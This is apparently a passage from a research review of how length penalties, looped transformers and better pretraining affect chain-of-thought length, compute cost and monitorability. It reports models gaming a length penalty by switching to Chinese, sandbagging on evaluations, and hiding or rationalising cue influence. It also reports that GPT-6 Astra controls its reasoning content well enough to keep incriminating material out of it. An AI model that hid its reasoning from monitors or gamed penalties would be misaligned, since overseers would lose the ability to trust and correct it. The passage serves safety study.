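On tasks without a checkable answer, the score often comes from a reward model, which can favour length for its own sake. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a review of published training methods, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax had to recalibrate its reward model repeatedly while training M1, because M1 learned to earn reward by writing at greater length. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the answers grew rapidly without a length penalty, while the length of the reasoning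 hardly changed. With the penalty, the answers were shorter and the reasoning grew at a moderate pace. A length penalty on the answer alone would leave the chain of thought unoptimized, so a developer with $\lambda = 0$ can still discourage overlong answers.

### Comparing each attempt with the others

A penalty of so much per token would fall most heavily on hard problems, which may need long reasoning. Several methods avoid this by comparing an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. One comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in January 2025. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give its length score for an attempt with $n_i$ tokens as

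$$u_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. A right answer earns $1 + \beta u_i$, where $\beta$ is the weight on length. A wrong answer earns $\beta \min(0, u_i)$, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

Arora and Zanette use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the lengths of the correct attempts. Their reward is

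$$R(y)\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n - \mu}{s}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies both rules to five attempts at one problem, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$.

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward under Kimi k1.5's rule | Reward under Arora and Zanette's rule |
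|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Right | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Right | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.10 | 0 |

Arora and Zanette penalize long reasoning, but even the longest right answer still gets a much higher reward than any wrong one. They prove that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealized setting, where the model can represent any set of responses and training finds the best one. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. With the largest penalty they tried, $\alpha = 0.4$, the reasoning shortened so fast that the model probably couldn't adapt, and accuracy fell more than with smaller penalties.

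Arora and Zanette also had to drop division by the standard deviation, the step that made a few stray words matter so much under DeepSeek's language reward. If every attempt at a problem is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the penalty coefficient $\alpha$. With rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest attempt gets a weight of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, however small $\alpha$ is. When they included this step, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

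A length penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ cut the 7B model's reasoning on MATH from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1 point. On AIME 2024, $\alpha = 0.2$ cut it from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 (36%), and accuracy fell by 2 points. The extra training took only 100 steps, or about 20 hours on eight GPUs.

But those figures compare the penalized model with the original, and outcome training alone also shortened the reasoning. Compared with the run at $\alpha = 0$, the penalty of 0.2 saved 22% of tokens on AIME and 77% on GSM8K. These figures are the relevant ones for the capability cost, because a developer with $\lambda = 0$ can still do the outcome training and gives up only what the penalty adds. That developer uses about 1.3 times as much compute for reasoning on competition problems and 4.3 times as much on grade-school ones, provided that accuracy is the same.

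### Training to a token budget

Another approach lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the target is $n^*$ and the model writes $n$ tokens, the reward is

$$R(y) - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.0003$, a right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. The model, L1-Exact, loses reward for stopping early as well as for running over, so it may pad its reasoning on easy problems. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling. Its reward is

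$$R(y)\cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" means that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. A right answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one earns less.

Aggarwal and Welleck started from a 1.5B model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a version of the same model trained without length control, with most of the difference on AIME. L1-Max matched that version, sometimes with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. The researchers trained all three with a context of 4,000 tokens because they lacked compute, so the comparison leaves out anything the original model gained from reasoning for longer.

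At very short lengths, this training taught L1-Max something new. It averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with about 720 tokens per problem, compared with 41.0% for a small non-reasoning Qwen model that used 752.

### Cutting off long attempts

ThinkPrune, a method from Hou and colleagues, cuts off each attempt at a limit of $L$ tokens during training, before scoring it, and has no explicit penalty for length. An attempt that hasn't reached its answer by then earns no reward, and one that finishes early gets no bonus. To avoid a sudden loss of accuracy, the researchers can lower the limit in rounds, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table gives results for these three rounds, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

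| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The first model became slightly more accurate with about a third of the tokens, but it had never been trained with reinforcement learning before, so the training probably improved it for reasons unrelated to length. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning, as any frontier reasoning model has, and both lost accuracy. QwQ-32B lost more on harder problems, dropping 1.3 points on MATH-500 with half the reasoning and 6.3 points on AIME with 45% less. Some of the reasoning the limit removed on the hardest problems must have been useful.

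ThinkPrune also shows how hard it is to say when a chain of thought is unoptimized. Every training run has a maximum response length, if only because memory is finite. A limit of tens of thousands of tokens, like R1-Zero's, affects few attempts, whereas a limit of 2,000 would cut off most of QwQ-32B's. Both limits work the same way, so whether one acts as a length penalty depends on how often the model reaches it.

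### The methods side by side

In 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried all three approaches on newer models, training them on about 2,200 competition problems. They measured token use and accuracy on MATH-500 and on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MMLU-Redux tokens | MMLU-Redux accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 4,406 | 92% | 1,595 | 89% |
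| | ThinkPrune | 1,781 | 91% | 588 | 86% |
| | Kimi k1.5's penalty | 855 | 91% | 382 | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 5,497 | 89% | 2,221 | 87% |
| | ThinkPrune | 1,061 | 93% | 671 | 86% |
| | Kimi k1.5's penalty | 893 | 90% | 490 | 85% |
| Olmo3-7B | none | 5,050 | 92% | 3,162 | 81% |
| | ThinkPrune | 3,410 | 93% | 1,763 | 80% |
| | Kimi k1.5's penalty | 1,467 | 90% | 590 | 77% |

Kimi k1.5's length penalty removed 71% to 84% of the reasoning on MATH-500 and changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. At $20 per million tokens, Qwen3-8B's reasoning would cost under 2 cents a problem instead of 9. Accuracy fell a little more on MMLU-Redux, by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics. L1 did much worse than in its original study. With a target of 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 68% or 69% on all three models.

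These savings are much larger than those Arora and Zanette found on AIME, but MATH-500 is easier, and the comparison is again with the untrained model, so some of the reduction might have come from outcome training alone. Other researchers have tried to protect accuracy on hard problems. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that adjusts the penalty during training based on the model's current accuracy, and another that penalizes long responses less.

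All of these results come from questions with short answers. An agent that reasons less before each action may take more wrong actions, and correcting them uses more tokens, so it could save less over a whole task than the savings per action suggest. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing agents with SHADE-Arena, which hides a second, harmful objective inside a long task, but even 32B models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

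### What shorter reasoning does to a monitor

A length penalty saves tokens but may make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, so a developer may have to give up some monitorability to get the savings. *Monitoring Monitorability* links longer reasoning to easier monitoring. A penalty also gives the model a small incentive to drop sentences that don't help it reach the answer, which may include admissions such as "the user seems to want me to say yes." Length pressure therefore works against what Korbak and colleagues call a model's propensity to reason in the open, though the model still has to write down the steps it can't do without.

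Reasoning length isn't the only influence on monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that giving a model more room to reason in training may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when performance improves. To find out what a length penalty does, researchers have to measure the same model before and after training with it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did this by planting cues in their questions. On medical questions, the cue was a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong. On questions of opinion or personal choice, it was information about what the user would like to hear. A monitor read only the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score is

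$$\text{TPR} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_0 \times \text{TNR}_1}$$

TPR measures how well the monitor flags answers that the cue caused. $\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and $\text{TNR}_1$ is the same share when the cue is present but the model answers differently. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

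Nobody can tell whether the cue caused any particular answer, so the researchers estimate the share of cued answers it caused. If the model gives the cued answer 20% of the time without the cue and 60% with it, the cue must have caused at least two thirds of the cued answers. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers then gets a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75. If both true negative rates (TNRs) are 0.9, the score is about 0.68.

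On the questions about users' preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, though some had cut their reasoning by 70%. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of who the user was and what they would probably think. On the medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token target, which lost more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

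These results suggest that accuracy can be used to roughly separate repetition from reasoning. Where training removed most of the tokens and accuracy held up, the lost text was mostly redundant for the task, and losing it seldom hurt monitoring much. The 512-token target removed reasoning that the models needed. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 20 to 24 points, and monitoring got worse too. Few developers would want to sell a model with that setting as its default, so in these experiments the savings a company would want did little damage to monitoring.

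The length of the reasoning mattered less than how far training had compressed it. Under the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote more than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, yet scored only 0.49 to Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The failures took two forms. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that it had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds, in 37% of cases, up from 11%. Checking only whether the reasoning mentions the cue would miss the second kind of failure.

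Length training had another effect, on how well the reasoning predicts what a model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately the text reflects what drives the model's decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result on either property doesn't establish the other, and here the two came apart. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models predict an answer first without the chain of thought, with accuracy $a_{\text{no}}$, and then with it, with accuracy $a_{\text{cot}}$. The measure is

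$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

or the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. The main cause was that the trained models had become less consistent, so that asking the same question twice more often produced different answers.

That inconsistency matters for capability too. The original Olmo3-7B, given patient records, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the rest. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor. Consistency rose on some other tasks, such as predicting whether a bank's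 customers would respond to marketing. Length training also made some models easier to mislead with the medical cues. Training with Kimi k1.5's penalty raised the effect of one cue on Olmo3-7B by almost 15 percentage points. A developer that avoids length penalties avoids these side effects, which an average accuracy score might not reveal.

Earlier studies disagree about whether length penalties make models harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models did learn to cheat the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because a simple word count registers few words in a language written without spaces. The study that sorted rewards into aligned, orthogonal and in conflict predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this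 on toy tasks.

The 2026 results are the broadest of these, but they don't test whether a monitor can catch an agent concealing a plan, which is the main purpose of monitoring. That is harder than noticing that a cue influenced an answer, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues told the monitor exactly which cue to look for. They also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained small add-on weights instead of the whole network. A long training run on a frontier model could change its reasoning much more. If it did, the kind of training that restored monitorability to a compressed model might repair part of the damage, though the model would then save fewer tokens.

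### Saving tokens without a length reward

A developer with $\lambda = 0$ can use methods that shorten reasoning without putting direct pressure on it. These methods count as substitutes in the net cost formula, and how much they recover depends on how short the reasoning has to be.

The crudest method is to stop the model at a token limit and make it answer. This works badly when the limit is tight. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the same starting model cut off by a method called S1. The cut-off model uses much of its budget restating the problem and is then interrupted mid-step. The gap narrows as the budget grows, because accuracy rises faster for S1 than for L1. At generous limits, a simple cut-off can beat some kinds of training. Arora and Zanette tried fine-tuning models on the models' own shortest correct solutions, and also tried training them to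 prefer short solutions to long ones. Both methods seemed to do worse than cutting the original model off at a fixed length.

A lower reasoning effort setting should do better than a forced stop, since the model can plan for a short answer from the start. Whether this leaves the chain of thought unoptimized depends on how the developer created the setting. L1 is in effect an effort setting with a token count, and its training scores length directly. A setting that relied only on instructions in the prompt would avoid this, but the model might not follow them closely. Lower effort also gives a monitor less to read, if the link between length and monitorability holds here. (Running a larger model at low effort is a separate option, which depends on how much a model can do without writing.)

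Routing sends easy tasks to a quick mode and keeps long reasoning for hard ones. Some models already have both modes. *open weight training practices and implications for cot* describes how Qwen3's developers fine-tuned it to answer without reasoning when the prompt contains certain tags. Routing looks promising because much of the waste is on easy tasks. Arora and Zanette's penalty saved 77% of tokens on those, compared with 22% on AIME.

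Suppose 80% of a company's tasks are easy and take 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and the other 20% are hard and take 14,000. The average is 5,200. A length penalty that saved 77% on the easy tasks and 22% on the hard ones would cut the average to about 2,740. A router that sent every easy task to a quick mode using 300 tokens, and left the hard ones alone, would cut it to 3,040.

| | Average tokens per task | Compared with the length penalty |
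|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5,200 | 1.9 times |
| Router only | 3,040 | 1.1 times |
| Length penalty only | 2,740 | – |

In this example the gross compute ratio $\rho$ is 1.9, but a developer that uses a router uses only about 11% more compute than one that uses a length penalty. This result assumes that the router never makes a mistake and that the quick mode handles easy tasks just as well. If the router sent a tenth of the hard tasks to the quick mode, up to 2% of all tasks could fail. The developer that uses a length penalty could also add a router. The quick mode also produces almost no reasoning for a monitor to read.

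Developers can also make each token cheaper. Arora and Zanette mention speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, and reducing the precision of a model's weights. Companies can use these methods with or without a length penalty. If the cost of a token halves, the savings lost by not using the penalty also halve in dollars, but they remain the same share of the total cost.

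Current evidence suggests that the substitutes for a length penalty recover most of the saving for a developer whose tasks are mainly easy and whose users can accept a generous token limit. They recover least for a developer that needs good answers within a few hundred tokens, because early stopping fails at that length and L1's results suggest that models have to learn to reason briefly. The studies described here at most compare a penalty with forced stopping. A direct comparison with the substitutes would need to train one model with and without a length penalty, give the unpenalized version the best available router and effort settings, and measure how many tokens each version uses at the same accuracy.

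### Which developers penalize length

Several developers have said that they reward shorter reasoning. Moonshot AI did so for Kimi k1.5 and also used a length penalty for Kimi K2. According to *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, that penalty was harsh enough that the finished model's reasoning is at most one paragraph long. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained a model for about 300 steps with L1-Exact's reward and 100 with L1-Max's, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. It presents length control as a practical need for a model that is expensive to run.

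Other companies' practices are harder to establish. The same review found that many open-weight developers don't say how much pressure they put on the chain of thought, but they may still use a length penalty.

Researchers also disagree on whether a length penalty counts as optimizing the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues include shortening it among the reasons a developer might apply "direct optimization pressure". Lewis-Lim and colleagues place length training somewhere between penalizing what the reasoning contains and rewarding only outcomes, because it puts pressure on length but not on content. A length penalty on the reasoning counts under the definition used here.

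OpenAI's rule about graders seems to allow a length penalty, but the Frontier Model Forum's advice, read strictly, does not, because a length penalty is meant to make outputs cheaper rather than better. A company that strictly followed the Forum's advice would have to give up the savings or find them elsewhere.

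## Replacing written reasoning with more computation per token

A length penalty trains a model to write less by scoring its chain of thought. A developer can avoid that scoring by building a network that does more computation before it writes each token, either by making the network larger or by sending information through some of its layers more than once. The developer can train either kind with outcome rewards alone, so the chain of thought is still unoptimized, but the model needs fewer written tokens.

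Choosing not to build a network that replaces written reasoning with more computation per token differs from choosing not to reward the reasoning, but estimates of the cost often include both because both keep a written record that a monitor can use. For example, OpenAI applied the term "monitorability tax" to a comparison between larger and smaller models, where the tax comes from running extra reasoning, not from leaving out a reward.

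### A smaller model that reasons for longer

That comparison comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI describes the test suite as 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to work out from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed.
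- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something measurable about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean squared, multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate:

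$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheats and wrongly flags 10 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The score can be misleading when the model rarely shows the behaviour the monitor is looking for. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they sampled each intervention problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without. They originally kept every problem on which the target behaviour was more common with the change. If the change has no real effect, close to half of the problems still pass this check by chance, and the monitor is penalised for missing an influence that didn't exist.

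This made monitorability appear to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) late in one of OpenAI's frontier training runs, when in fact the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to measure how well the monitor detects it.

OpenAI compared model sizes by training a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and recorded its average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces. Interpolating between effort levels let them compare the monitorability of two models with the same pass rate.

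OpenAI found that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could often run a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more inference compute. A chart shows the compute multipliers for particular pairs of models, but OpenAI's written account doesn't give a general figure.

A rough formula shows what the multiplier depends on. The computation needed for one token is approximately proportional to the number of parameters $N$, so if the small model writes $n_s$ tokens and the large one $n_l$, the ratio of their inference compute is

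$$\frac{N_s\, n_s}{N_l\, n_l}$$

Suppose the large model has ten times as many parameters and writes 1,000 tokens. If the small model needs 20,000 tokens to match it, the small model uses twice as much compute. If it needs only 8,000, it uses 20% less, and the developer would have a reason to choose it even without a monitor. The multiplier depends on the pass rate the developer wants, and it should become very large near the limit of what the small model can do.

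The developer could also spend the extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that the small model would then be slightly less capable but much easier to monitor. These results correspond to the compute ratio $\rho$ and the performance gap $\Delta$ defined earlier, but they compare two model sizes rather than training with and without a score on the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't describe scoring the reasoning of any model in the family, so the experiment doesn't measure how much capability such a score would have added.

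OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend in monitorability, possibly by chance. The capability tests also closely resembled the training tasks. The comparison ignores waiting time. In the example, even if the small model writes tokens five times as fast, its 20,000 tokens take four times as long as the large model's 1,000. Comparing only inference compute also leaves out an advantage of the small model, which costs less to train.

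Running the large model at low effort and questioning it afterwards may take less compute. OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked follow-ups such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor then read the new chain of thought as well. This improved monitorability on average across four OpenAI reasoning models, especially at low effort. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up, without the reasoning behind it.

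The developer needs to run follow-ups only on the tasks it wants to examine more closely. If a follow-up uses as much compute as the original task and the developer runs one on 5% of tasks, total compute rises by 5%, compared with 100% for the small model that needed twice as much. The results are preliminary, and the developer still needs some way to choose which 5% of tasks to follow up on.

### Sending information through the same layers again

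A larger model does more work per token because it has more parameters. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, gets more work out of the parameters a model already has. It produces one token as follows:

1. The network turns the latest token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through the first few layers.
2. A block of middle layers transforms the vector.
3. The result goes back to the start of the same block, which applies the same weights again.
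4. After a set number of passes, the vector continues to the last layers, which choose the next token.

If there are $p$ layers before the block, $k$ layers in it and $q$ after it, and the vector goes through the block $r$ times, the depth of computation per token is

$$D = p + rk + q$$

If a model has 10 layers before a block, 80 in it and 10 after it, running the block twice gives a depth of 180 from 100 layers of weights. No text appears between the two passes, so a monitor can't read what happens there.

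Greater depth reduces the minimum number of tokens a model has to write. If a problem needs $S$ layer operations in strict sequence, a model that performs $D$ of them per token has to write at least about $S/D$ tokens. For $S = 100{,}000$, that is 1,000 tokens at a depth of 100 and 500 at a depth of 200. Models write far more than this minimum, so the formula doesn't predict how long their reasoning will be, but it shows that doubling the depth can't remove the need to write on hard problems.

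The newsletter Understanding AI explains the commercial appeal with the example of a model that loops through its 100 layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a model with 200 layers, but it needs less memory and so costs less to deploy. It does not do less arithmetic, though. The table counts one token passing through one layer as one unit of work. It assumes a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, and the reasoning lengths are invented.

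| Model | Layers in memory | Work per token | Reasoning tokens | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers | 100 | 100 | 6,000 | 900,000 |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 100 | 200 | 3,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 100 | 200 | 1,500 | 900,000 |
| 200 layers | 200 | 200 | 1,500 | 900,000 |

Halving the reasoning doesn't offset the extra computation of the second pass, because the model also does twice the work on every token of the prompt and the answer. In this example, the looped model has to cut its reasoning by three quarters to break even with the ordinary 100-layer model. Otherwise the developer pays more per task in the hope of better answers. The looped model's advantage over the 200-layer model is that it needs less memory for weights, since it stores half as many. Its KV cache may be no smaller, because each pass adds its own entries unless the designers make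 the passes share them.

Published research suggests larger savings. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, writes that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power, which would be a compute ratio of 2 to 10. But Kahn doesn't name the studies or say whether the saving is in training or in use. The saving also depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison, as the table shows.

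Continuous-thought methods, such as Coconut, go further by feeding the final vector from each reasoning step back into the network as its next input, instead of choosing a token. This can let more information pass between steps, because a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, while the vector may contain thousands of numbers. The model can take many steps this way and start writing only when it gives its answer. A looped model with a small, fixed number of passes still writes a token after each set of passes, so a monitor has something to read.

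Researchers call reasoning in vectors "neuralese". It would easily beat written reasoning if only the channel mattered, but models that use it may be hard to train. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes a researcher, under the name xuan, who thinks this difficulty makes it unlikely that a frontier model does the equivalent of 100 full passes before each token. xuan also compares limited looping to stacking more layers. On that view, a developer that builds a deeper network to avoid loops uses some extra memory and gains little monitorability.

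### What OpenAI changed in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source said the technique had improved the model's performance. Recurrent depth would also let OpenAI get more out of a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

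Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. He promised to share more details of the architecture later.

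Depth is a sensible measure because it covers both extra layers and extra loops. By the formula above, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write at least half as many tokens as GPT-4 would for the same sequence of operations. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so this is good evidence that Astra can't work through long problems without writing out its reasoning. But Pachocki's figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, so it doesn't rule out a more than twofold increase over Astra's immediate predecessor if that model was shallower than GPT-4.

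Astra is nevertheless much better than earlier models at working without written reasoning. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which its odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting point:

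| Other model's success rate | Astra's success rate at 8.6 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated how long a mathematics problem Astra can handle without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. *astra is hard to monitor* interprets the result as about 30 minutes and says that Astra's general ability would have suggested 5 to 9 minutes. AISI had limited time for testing, and it warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

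These results don't show how much users gain. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, because it doesn't consider that mode worthwhile. Users benefit only if the same ability gives them better answers, or equally good answers from fewer tokens, when reasoning is on. Astra does write shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were trained differently, so the difference in token counts doesn't measure how many tokens the loops saved.

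OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Much of the decrease seems to come from the shorter reasoning. When Astra writes at length, a monitor can still learn a good deal. OpenAI's usual monitors, which are given actions as well as reasoning, still work reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI.

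The system card also reports how well models follow instructions about what their reasoning should contain. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. This ability could help a model keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. It isn't obvious why a second pass through some layers would increase it so much.

OpenAI's researchers blame other changes. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. He said control over the reasoning had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Pachocki gives three causes in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, some of which developers have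 to supervise. They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter without any written reasoning.

*astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this explains everything. It argues that the decline is larger than the trend in capability would predict, and that nobody seems to have forecast it. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, the opposite of what happened with Astra. The post lists recurrent depth as one of several possible causes, along with accidental pressure on the chain of thought. These are good reasons to think that something changed, but they don't point to recurrent depth in particular.

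Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt feared that the natural next step was to increase the hidden reasoning until the model hardly needed text. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. A year earlier, the position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had cited research on a similar technique when it asked developers to preserve readable reasoning.

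If loops bring large savings and one company adopts them, its competitors lose more by refusing, since customers can compare prices. An agreement among developers would remove much of that competitive loss, though each would still forgo the savings. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who have since left OpenAI, wrote in a joint letter that frontier companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't quantify the limit.

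### Better pretraining also reduces the need to write

Pachocki's point about pretraining is easier to test than his other two. Before a model learns to reason, it learns to predict text, and its developers measure its success by perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

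Pachocki and colleagues found in their study of November 10, 2026 that models with lower perplexity before further training reasoned better without writing text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same strong correlation and concludes that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. In the same post, draganover adds that changes such as Astra's reported loops can increase the effect, and asks every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to reasoning without text in its own models.

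OpenAI's published perplexities fit this account fairly well. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training, including the training that taught models to reason in writing. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. If the correlation holds, reasoning without text should improve slowly until late 2025 and quickly afterwards.

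The measurements are open to doubt. Changing how a model splits text into tokens changes its perplexity, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi isn't sure the graph corrects for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little text the models had not seen in training. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the graph's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

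If better pretraining reduces models' need to write out their reasoning, refusing to use looped architectures would only slow the loss of written reasoning. A developer that wanted to stop the loss would also have to limit pretraining, and would give up far more capability than by avoiding one architecture. Anyone estimating the lost capability would have to state whether the estimate includes the loss from limiting pretraining. OpenAI's earlier experiment with large and small models in effect included it, since the large models had more pretraining as well as more computation per token.

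Pretraining is also hard to separate from architecture. If loops help a network predict text, they lower its perplexity, so researchers who compare models by perplexity will attribute part of the loops' effect to pretraining. The claim that Astra became harder to monitor because it is more intelligent therefore doesn't rule out the loops as a cause, since they may be one of the reasons it is more intelligent.

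Neither the reports on Astra nor OpenAI's summary of its November study isolates how much capability the architecture adds. According to the summary, some architectural changes help when a model can't write out its reasoning, but a customer wants to know how much they help when it can. To measure that, a developer would have to train two models on the same data with the same compute, one with loops and one without, and compare their accuracy and cost per task with written reasoning allowed. Adding a deeper model without loops would show how much of the gain comes from depth and how much from reusing the weights.

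## Why the size of the cost is still poorly measured

Paired training runs could also measure what a reward on the reasoning adds to a model's capability. A developer would keep the architecture fixed and change only the reward:

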